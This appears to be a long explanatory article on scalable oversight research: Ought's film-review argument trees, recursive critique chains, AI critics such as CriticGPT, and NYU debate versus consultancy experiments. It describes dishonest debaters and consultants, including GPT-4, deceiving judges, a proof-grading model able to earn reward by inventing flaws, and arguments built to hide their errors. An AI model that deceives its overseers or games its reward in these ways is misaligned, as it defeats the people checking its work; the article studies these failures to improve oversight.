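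Recent work on checking mathematics, where the strict rule is plainly right, shows the same trade-off. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded every step of 200 solutions by AI models and counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an AI verifier that accepts a proof only after verifying each step. In a set of 21 proofs, it rejected all 10 flawed ones, including two that a model reading each proof as a whole had accepted, but it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 relied on a convention that specialists leave unstated, which the verifier did not assume. Sun's verifier kept a detailed record of each step's context, and a human judge who sees a step in isolation has even less to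 go on when the step depends on something unstated.

### What the judges got right

At depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51. So they could tell little about whether a claim was true from how plausible it sounded.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 percent of the accepted claims true. The best settings gave these results:

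| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought wrote that it restricted the analysis to 49, so the three rows don't compare exactly the same trees.

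Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so the gains are modest. They also look larger than they should, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. With settings fitted this way, even the depth-0 judges, who had no evidence, scored 0.55 and accepted no false claims. Judges got 34 trees right at depth 2 and 33 at depth 1, and Ought said its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

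Other settings gave noticeably different results at depth 2. Accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75, the same as for judges without evidence. Ought called the method brittle for this reason.

The best depth-2 setting is strange because one judge could cause a whole tree to be rejected by rating a single step well below 23 percent. With about seven judges per step, the 1st percentile it uses is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. An average depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgments. If each judgment on a valid tree had a 3 percent chance of being well below 23 percent, independently of the others, about 38 percent of valid trees would be accepted, close to the 42 percent accepted in the experiment.

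Ought also measured each tree's weakest step by the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, which is less sensitive to one stray estimate. This gives better evidence that the judges, who had never seen the review, noticed something wrong with the false arguments. The weakest step came out below 25 percent in nine of the 25 trees for false claims and in only one of the trees for true claims.

### Why judges of the same step disagreed

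Judges disagreed widely about most steps, whereas Ought had expected only occasional mistakes that several judges per step would smooth out. They also leaned towards belief, with average estimates above 50 percent for most steps, including steps about claims that the experts knew to be false. The experts thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did. Judges accepted some true claims almost unanimously, but they rejected no false claim as consistently.

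This tendency explains why such a low percentile worked best. If Ought had used the average estimate for each step, more false claims would have passed. But a low estimate can come from the one careful reader in the group or from the one who misunderstood, and there is no way to know which from the percentile alone.

Linguists have studied this kind of disagreement with far more judges per item. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined 450 pairs of texts. For each pair, about 100 people had judged whether the second text followed from the first. In one pair, a speaker says that something is absurd and "Sir James nodded again." Of the 100 judges, 63 said it followed that Sir James thought it absurd, and 35 said the text left this open. Both answers are reasonable, depending on how strictly one reads. The pairs came from a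 set on which earlier judges had not fully agreed, in some cases splitting three to two, so they overstate how often people disagree. But they show that careful people can disagree over a single short step.

Such disagreement also tends to persist. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had 50 people grade each inference and found that the disagreements were reproducible. If film-review judges are similar, a larger panel would measure their disagreement more precisely without showing who is right. Ought also suspected that its instructions were unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

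The problem may be worse on the questions researchers want these methods for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that most oversight methods assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some subtasks of hard research questions, such as how relevant a given experiment is to the safety of an AI system. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true. They also point out that uncertain answers to different subtasks may share a mistaken assumption, in which case combining them as if they were independent produces too much confidence.

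### False claims that passed

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. It counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, although the precision and recall it published for this setting imply that eight false claims passed. Errors often had several causes.

In eight of the nine false claims, judges overlooked missing evidence. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world although China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

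- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*, though together they seem to establish the root claim. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out. Rebuttals could only be quotes, and no quote from the review can show that something is missing from the argument. In OpenAI's debates, the honest player could have objected in her own words to how the subclaims fit together. Ought proposed letting rebutters write their own claims and support them with quotes.

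Readers often let small additions like this one pass. Jiang and de Marneffe give the example of a text stating that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. A second sentence repeats this and adds "said the report". The text mentions no report, but 97 of 100 people still judged that the second sentence followed from it. They may have treated the addition as irrelevant, which is harmless when it is irrelevant, but the whole China claim depended on its addition.

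An experiment with AI judges suggests a way to make such gaps easier to see. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models answers that left out half of what a reference answer contained. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of these answers as incomplete when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, but 87 percent when it split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part. In the China case, a judge could list what the root claim requires, including gladness about the political statement in particular, and look for support for each item, instead of checking only the subclaims that the expert chose to supply.

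Other false claims passed because a quote was misleading out of context. One was that "the film features a group of high-school activists", supported by the reviewer's remarks that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film becomes one "about slumming brats". The reviewer was calling immature adults "kids" and "brats". Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as one activist having graduated from college, but the second expert found it hard to fit these details into a short quote.

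In the general pattern Ought described, a short quote makes the false claim more than 60 percent likely, but the full review brings it below 10 percent. Rebuttal quotes were limited to about 200 characters. In some cases 300 would have been enough, so a longer limit would solve the problem. In others, the relevant context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. The rebutter then needs to gather several passages and explain what they show together, which amounts to building her own argument tree.

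Ought also thought that eight of the nine trees contained steps too complex for a judge to handle well, for example because they depended on fine points of wording. Three of the nine root claims were not necessarily false, so in those cases the expert may have been as much at fault as the judges.

### True claims that failed

Half of the twelve rejected true claims rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review describes how a woman named Ruth puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a man in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. No single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good, but the passage as a whole is warm about it, which a few short quotes can't show. Short quotes also fall short when a reviewer spends two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the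 word.

Ought expected larger trees to help here because they leave room to discuss such nuances. But under the weakest-link rule, every added step is another chance to reject a true claim. Larger trees would therefore help only if the added discussion made judges much more reliable on each step, and an experiment that stopped at depth 2 can't show whether it would.

The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve failures. They wrote vague claims, picked weak evidence or, in three trees, made subclaims needlessly specific. An overly specific subclaim can make a tree fail even when the root claim is true, because the whole tree fails if the judge rightly rejects one subclaim.

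### Leaks between steps and other caveats

Ought listed several flaws in the experiment. The same expert wrote each root claim and built its tree, and Ought told the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Their claims also stayed close to the text, so the results reveal little about claims that need longer chains of inference. All this should have made the task easier than it would have been with randomly sampled claims. Ought took its mixed results as a sign that it had at least not happened to pick a convenient set of claims.

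The judges were not fully isolated. Because the pool of participants was limited, many people judged several steps of the same tree and could have carried knowledge from one step to the next. Ought avoided such assignments when it could, asked participants whether they had seen related material, and excluded their judgments if they said yes. No participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions depended partly on people noticing and admitting what they remembered, and any leak weakens the experiment as a test of judging steps without seeing the rest of the tree.

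The comparison between depths was uneven too. Depth-2 judges who assessed a root claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 of each kind of quote. Some of the extra text was boilerplate, but it still gave depth 2 a small advantage, and depth 2 did barely better even with it. The number of judges per step also varied, which matters at a setting as extreme as the 1st percentile, because the lowest of ten estimates will usually be lower than the lowest of four. Ought had not preregistered its analysis and adjusted the instructions slightly while collecting data. It also had not checked whether its experts were worse at supporting false claims than true ones, in which case judges might have been responding to clumsy arguments.

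Rohin Shah summarised the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and advised against reading much into the low accuracy at depth 2. He found it plausible that film reviews were the problem and that the method would do better on questions with clearer answers. Three of the false positives and five of the false negatives had doubtful root claims, which gives his view some support. The persistent disagreement over single inferences counts against it, at least for arguments in ordinary language.

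Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits questions in a similar way. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for instance, Elicit might ask whether the participants knew what they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. In 2022, Ought recalled that choosing a task for the human experiments was about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly.

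## Judging critiques of critiques

Ought gave each judge one step of an argument and tried to hide the rest. In a *critique chain*, the argument isn't split into subclaims, and each person sees everything written so far and evaluates the assessments from the level below. If the method works, someone who can't check an answer directly might still be able to tell which of two reviews of it is right, or which of two reviews of those reviews is right.

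Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, wrote that AI can help people evaluate hard work only if the help is easier to evaluate than the work itself. For example, confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed that criticising a critique is likewise easier than writing one, and that the same holds at every level above. They argued that reviewing a mathematical proof from scratch is harder than reviewing a critique of it, because the critique already identifies the key steps.

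### How the chain works

Wen and colleagues, who last revised their paper in January 2026, defined the levels as follows:

- **Answer:** one person solves a question and explains the solution.
- **Critique:** another person reads two answers, assesses them and gives his or her own answer to the question.
- **Critique of critiques:** a further person reads the two answers and two critiques of them, assesses the critiques and answers the question.
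- **Third-level critique:** someone reads all of this and two critiques of critiques, and answers the question again.

People at any level of critique may side with one earlier view, accept both or reject both, while a debate judge usually has to pick a winner. They also have more to read at each level, up to six earlier texts for a third-level critique, whereas recursion in an argument tree leaves the judge with one small claim.

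The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science and technology, and most had worked full time labelling data. Wen and colleagues took the questions from Chinese exams and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks: English reading, Chinese reading, mathematics, civil service reasoning questions and visual puzzles. The English was hard for this group, while the mathematics came from the easier part of the university entrance exam. The researchers assigned people to levels at random, allowed 20 minutes per question at each level and told participants not to consult outside references.

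### Comparison with votes of equal effort

A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work, namely two answers, two critiques and the final assessment. If it beats a single answer, the reason may just be that five people did better than one. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that also took five pieces of work. One was a vote among five answers, and the other was a vote among three critiques of the same two answers. The results, in percent correct, were:

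| Task | Single answer | Single critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

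Accuracy rose with each level in every task, but voting on single critiques achieved much of the same gain. On average, a critique of critiques scored 4.6 points higher than a single critique and 1.6 points higher than a vote among three critiques. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the extra level gained about one question per task over voting. In Chinese reading it gained nothing over voting, and in English the difference was a small fraction of a question.

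The largest gap was 4 points in mathematics, or between two and three questions. Wen and colleagues' tables give no margins of error. A score near 84 percent on 64 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so none of these gaps is clearly more than chance.

Two of the tasks included a third level of critique. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for a single answer to 82.5 percent for a critique, 90.6 percent for a critique of critiques and 93.8 percent for a third-level critique. A third-level critique takes seven pieces of work, and a simple vote among seven answers scored 85.9 percent, which achieved 72 percent of the total gain. A vote among three critiques of critiques came within two questions of the third-level result. In English, the third level scored 67.2 percent, two or three questions better than the best vote.

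The chain did at least as well as the best equal-effort vote in all seven comparisons, so there may be a small real benefit. Wen and colleagues also compared each level with a count of the answers given by earlier people in the chain. In mathematics this count scored 81.3 percent and the critique of critiques scored 90.6 percent, and they concluded that people were adding new insights. But the count gives the two original answers as much weight as the better-informed critiques, so it is easier to beat than the equal-effort votes.

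The pieces of work treated as equal effort in those votes took somewhat different amounts of time. In Chinese reading, an answer took 17.8 minutes on average, a critique 13.9 and a critique of critiques 10.3. The whole chain therefore took about 74 minutes of people's time, while the vote among critiques took about 77 and was equally accurate. In mathematics, the final assessment took slightly longer than an answer.

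Wen and colleagues interpret the shorter times in most tasks and the higher confidence as signs that the work gets easier. But confidence is a poor guide here, since in English it rose from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale even though 39 percent of the critiques of critiques still ended in a wrong answer. People of similar ability also worked at every level, so the results can't show whether someone unable to write a good critique could still judge one.

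### People judging AI critiques

A second set of experiments came closer to testing this, with harder mathematics and an English test for language majors. Two versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight language model, wrote everything except the final assessment, which came from a person. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and the larger 72 billion. Both outscored the participants, though the smaller one only barely did so in mathematics. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the models always or never got right. People's accuracy, in percent, was:

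| Task and model | Unaided answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four chains. In the fourth it rose, but it had fallen from the first level to the second, so no chain improved at every level. Averaged over all four, accuracy was 64.5 percent at the second level and 64.1 percent at the third. The individual changes are small enough to be chance, so the data don't show that a third level lowers accuracy. But they count against the claim that each level is easier than the one below, at least when the work under review comes from a more capable author. In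 mathematics with the smaller model, people spent 16.6 minutes on the third level, compared with 23.9 on the second, and were slightly less accurate. They may have found the task easier, or they may have checked less.

Wen and colleagues instead emphasise how people's accuracy compared with the model's own accuracy one level down. People did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. But the tables for this part of the study include no equal-effort votes, so a vote among several AI answers might have done as well without human help.

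Much of the improvement over unaided answers could also come from people adopting what the model wrote. In English, their accuracy rose from 34.4 to 67.2 percent when they could read two answers from the larger model, one question better than the model's own 65.6 percent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested something similar with GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was least confident. Seeing its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, while the model alone scored 37.7 percent. People gained 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

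An overseer needs to do well when the model is wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't report how people did when both earlier texts were mistaken, but they did for chains written and judged entirely by AI. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the right answer in 98.4 percent of its critiques when both answers it was given were correct, and in 1.1 percent when both were wrong. When one was right and one wrong, it chose correctly 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for such split cases at the second level and 52.3 percent at the third. Extra levels therefore didn't help this model resolve disagreements. It is a small model from 2024, and Wen and colleagues suggest that training models specifically to criticise would help.

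### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The wrong answers and critiques in the study were honest mistakes, since nobody was assigned to mislead anyone. Comparing or counting answers works because different people often make different mistakes. A dishonest critic who knows the right answer could choose the error that reviewers are least likely to notice and write a critique supporting it. To test the method against such critics, an experimenter would have to assign some critics to defend wrong answers, as the OpenAI team did with its debaters.

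People at each level also saw all the earlier work. Instead of judging two critiques, someone could reread the question and the answers and solve the problem with a few extra hints. The scores don't distinguish between the two. People could do this because the questions were short enough for everyone to read in full, which won't be true of the work these methods are ultimately meant for. An obfuscated argument would add another problem, because if neither critic can find the flaw, the next person has two critiques that both miss it.

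Multiple-choice scoring also hides cases where people choose the right option for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies focus far more on whether the judge reached the right verdict than on whether the judge found the actual flaw. For their own dataset, people with programming expertise reviewed GPT-4's explanations of why 648 programs did or didn't work. Every explanation reached the correct verdict, but the reviewers found problems in 323 of them.

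### Whether critiques help people find errors

There is better evidence that a single level of critique helps. In the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people looked for flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a language model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws.

A higher count could also mean that people were accepting bad critiques of good summaries. To check, the researchers had some summary writers plant a subtle flaw and record what it was. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted group's critiques to be valid, about the same as the 73 percent for people working alone, so the additional critiques weren't mostly false alarms.

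This study did include deliberate deception, but only in the summaries. The model that wrote the critiques was meant to help. The task was also fairly easy. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The models could often recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, much like an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where.

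OpenAI later tried critiques on code, with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that their model CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They also reported more bugs that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

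CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated answers that had been rated flawless, without a critique, 6 percent got a similarly poor rating. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

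The same study suggests that critiques may not always be easy to judge. People comparing critiques agreed with each other more when they could see a description of the real bug, which an overseer wouldn't normally have. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of a larger plan to use AI help at successive levels, and said they didn't know whether further steps would work.

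Judging critiques can also take a lot of expert time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, even though the scientists knew the subfields. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0 percent on a measure that combined correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2 percent for those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

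But the AI reviewers repeated each other much more. Kim and colleagues measured an overlap of 21 percent between two AI reviewers and 3 percent between two human ones. Some of the AI overlap may come from models noticing the same real problem. To the extent that they also share mistakes, a vote among AI critiques will correct fewer errors than a vote among human ones, and a chain built on such critiques will have the same weakness.

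The clearest recent support for judging critiques comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and list their flaws. When they rewarded it only for giving the right grade, it could get the full reward even if it invented flaws in a proof that deserved a low grade for other reasons. They therefore used experts' ratings to train a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. With its feedback, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The second model gave these quality scores itself, so they are weaker evidence than experts' scores would be.

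Shao and colleagues report that, for both people and models, checking a listed flaw is easier than finding one. This claim is narrower than Wen and colleagues' hypothesis because it applies only to critiques that name a flaw. If a critic finds no flaw in a proof, the next reader can verify that only by going through the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore generated many independent analyses of each proof and labelled it correct only if none of the reported flaws held up when checked.

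## Human debaters in debates that do not branch

Splitting an argument into small steps is worth the trouble only if judges do badly when they read the whole exchange. OpenAI's free-text debates suggested that they do, but no figures were published. The best figures for unbranched debate between people come from three studies at New York University (NYU), all based on the same collection of questions. In the first two, arguments for both answers didn't help judges. In the third, judges did clearly better with debate than with the alternative. None of the three included branching debates, so they give no direct comparison, but they show how well judges can do without a tree.

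### Questions about a long story

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built from texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. To find questions that required more than skimming, the researchers showed each one to five people, who had 40 seconds to search the text and then five seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of these readers got it wrong while readers with unlimited time got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard. The majority vote of three new readers who took their time was right on 93.5 percent of a sample of all questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones.

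An experimenter can create an expertise gap with such questions by letting the debaters read the story and showing the judge only the passages they quote. Since the stories are obscure fiction, the judge can't know the answer beforehand. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called this a proxy that researchers use because repeatable tests of oversight are hard to design. The setup also limits how long a debate can run. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three studies, pointed out in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that debaters who keep quoting will eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge can then read the story and ignore the debaters.

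### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each question had two options, the correct one and a wrong one that earlier readers had found tempting. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, plus up to three quotes. Every time a judge chose the writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

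The 194 judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and another 30 to choose an answer. They could see the full story, unlike the judge in a hidden-text debate. Over three rounds, judges alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with both writers' quotes, and the story with the quotes and the arguments. No judge answered the same question under more than one condition.

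Judges did best with the story and the quotes, and adding the arguments did not help. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had both fooled hurried readers and tempted careful ones. On these, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotes added, and 71.7 percent with the quotes and arguments added.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that this was because neither argument responded to the other, whereas the strength of debate may be that each side can point out the other's mistakes. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. But judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

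The time limit seems an unlikely explanation, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the median judge with arguments in the main study finished in 57 seconds. The judges may have rushed because they were paid by the task. Each additional quote also made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

### Adding a rebuttal

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), gave each side a rebuttal. Professional writers wrote the rebuttals to the first study's arguments. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges still had access to the story. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain.

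The bonuses at first made it worthwhile to answer when at least 60 percent sure. Judges turned out to be overconfident, so the researchers raised this to 75 percent for a second set of questions. The final judgments, in percent, were:

| What judges saw | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotes | 60 | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Story, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 60 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
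| Story and quotes | 75 | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Story, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 75 | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Excluding abstentions, judges under the looser rule were right 81 percent of the time without arguments and 78 percent with them, a difference that wasn't significant. Under the stricter rule, they were right 83 percent of the time both with and without arguments.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the texts, and every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. About nine in ten rebuttals answered the opposing argument. Writers defending wrong answers took facts out of context or lied, which put them at a strong disadvantage when the story plainly settled the question. But for some questions, such as those about a story's mood, both answers were somewhat defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made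 the task especially hard for debate.

One of their examples suggests another reason. The question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest writer argued that the ship's "masters" were probably bounty hunters because they wanted their captives intact. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. As in Ought's film-review trees, no quote can prove that a text leaves something out. But a judge with the story on screen can search it for "bounty" and then hardly needs either argument.

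### Debaters who have to answer a judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team and six members of the research team. Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two possible answers, and states a probability for each.
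2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes from the story.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, asks questions or makes demands, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. In later rounds the debaters write one after the other, and the judge sees both statements together.

The software highlighted verified quotes, which were copied word for word from the story, and showed where each one came from. Judges could therefore trust that these quotes were accurate, but not that a debater had interpreted them correctly.

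A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. With no extra rounds, a judge who says 50 percent scores −1, and one who is 99 percent sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Debaters' scores depended on the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Everyone competed for places on leaderboards, with rewards that Bowman described as "cookies and praise", and received an hourly wage whatever they scored.

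The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50 percent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge got as much text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which the rater can't check what the model says and nobody contradicts it. It is a harsh baseline, since ordinary AI systems aren't forced to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, added a milder version called open consultancy, in which the AI consultant chooses which answer to defend.

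Between February and August 2023 the team collected 413 sessions, some with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. All the judges were human:

| Setting | Sessions | Correct (%) | Rounds | New quoted characters per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
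| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was 10 points more accurate than consultancy (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Accuracy fell short of the 90 percent that OpenAI had aimed for in its physics debates, though the better half of the judges reached it.

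The statistical evidence isn't strong. The p-value stayed just below the usual threshold of 0.05 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also added consultancy only in June, after months of debates, so participants had practised the two formats to different degrees.

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68 percent as long as consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more in each round. Multiplying the published averages gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so judges saved much less reading than the 68 percent suggests. The saving in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5 percent of the story on average and consultants 5.8 percent.

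Human debate was also the only setting in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering 50 percent and stopping. Confident mistakes account for much of the low scoring. Even when judges in human debates were at least 95 percent sure, they were right only 88 percent of the time. Bowman found the result both reassuring and worrying, because participants had taken part for several hours a week over several months and no easy way remained to make the judges reliable.

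### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The model quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters. More than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with the other side's points.

Judges were more accurate in consultancy with GPT-4 than with human consultants because GPT-4 was worse at deceiving them. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer, at 74 percent, than when it defended the wrong one. They could reject an answer after catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, but if they caught no lie, they couldn't be sure the answer was correct. Michael and colleagues concluded that better debaters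 make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. The results fit that conclusion, but the differences between the GPT-4 and human sessions weren't significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill.

### What went wrong when judges were wrong

The researchers labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often giving several for one session. Their published percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

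In 13 of the 25 consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 11 of the 24 debates they failed to use an important passage when it was needed. In five, the debaters didn't respond to each other properly. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in nine debates, and in seven the dishonest debater appealed to a mistaken intuition the judge held.

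Judges ended six of the wrongly decided debates after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. One was about whether a character named Robert felt anything about killing a man or had become purely logical. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear on his cheek. The judge found this weak, didn't expect another round to add much, and ended the debate, having assigned 70 percent probability to the wrong answer.

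Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round. This may well help, but they labelled only the wrong verdicts, so nobody knows how often judges stopped early and were right. A judge did so in at least one of the five human debates they published as a random sample.

Honest debaters also lost by making false statements. One debater misread where some stolen emeralds were hidden, admitted it when the opponent produced the passage, and lost partly because the judge thought the mistake was a lie. The NYU team had dropped the rule that a debater caught lying must lose, because its honest debaters sometimes made mistakes, but judges often applied the rule anyway.

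### Finding the decisive passage

When honest debaters did find the right passage, a judge's question could make it decisive. In one debate, the honest side quoted a character who says that small asteroids belong "to whoever happens to be on them". The dishonest debater replied that the character was lying. The judge asked for evidence, got none, and ended up 99 percent confident in the correct answer.

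To compare the formats, the researchers picked another question, about a spy story in which a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The question is whether he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats or to cause trouble for the Americans. The second answer is wrong, but a good quote supports it. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

The judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer because they had overlooked the weapons in the honest debater's evidence. The honest debater objected, and the judge admitted the mistake and asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The next quote showed Pashkov planting the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99 percent sure of the correct answer.

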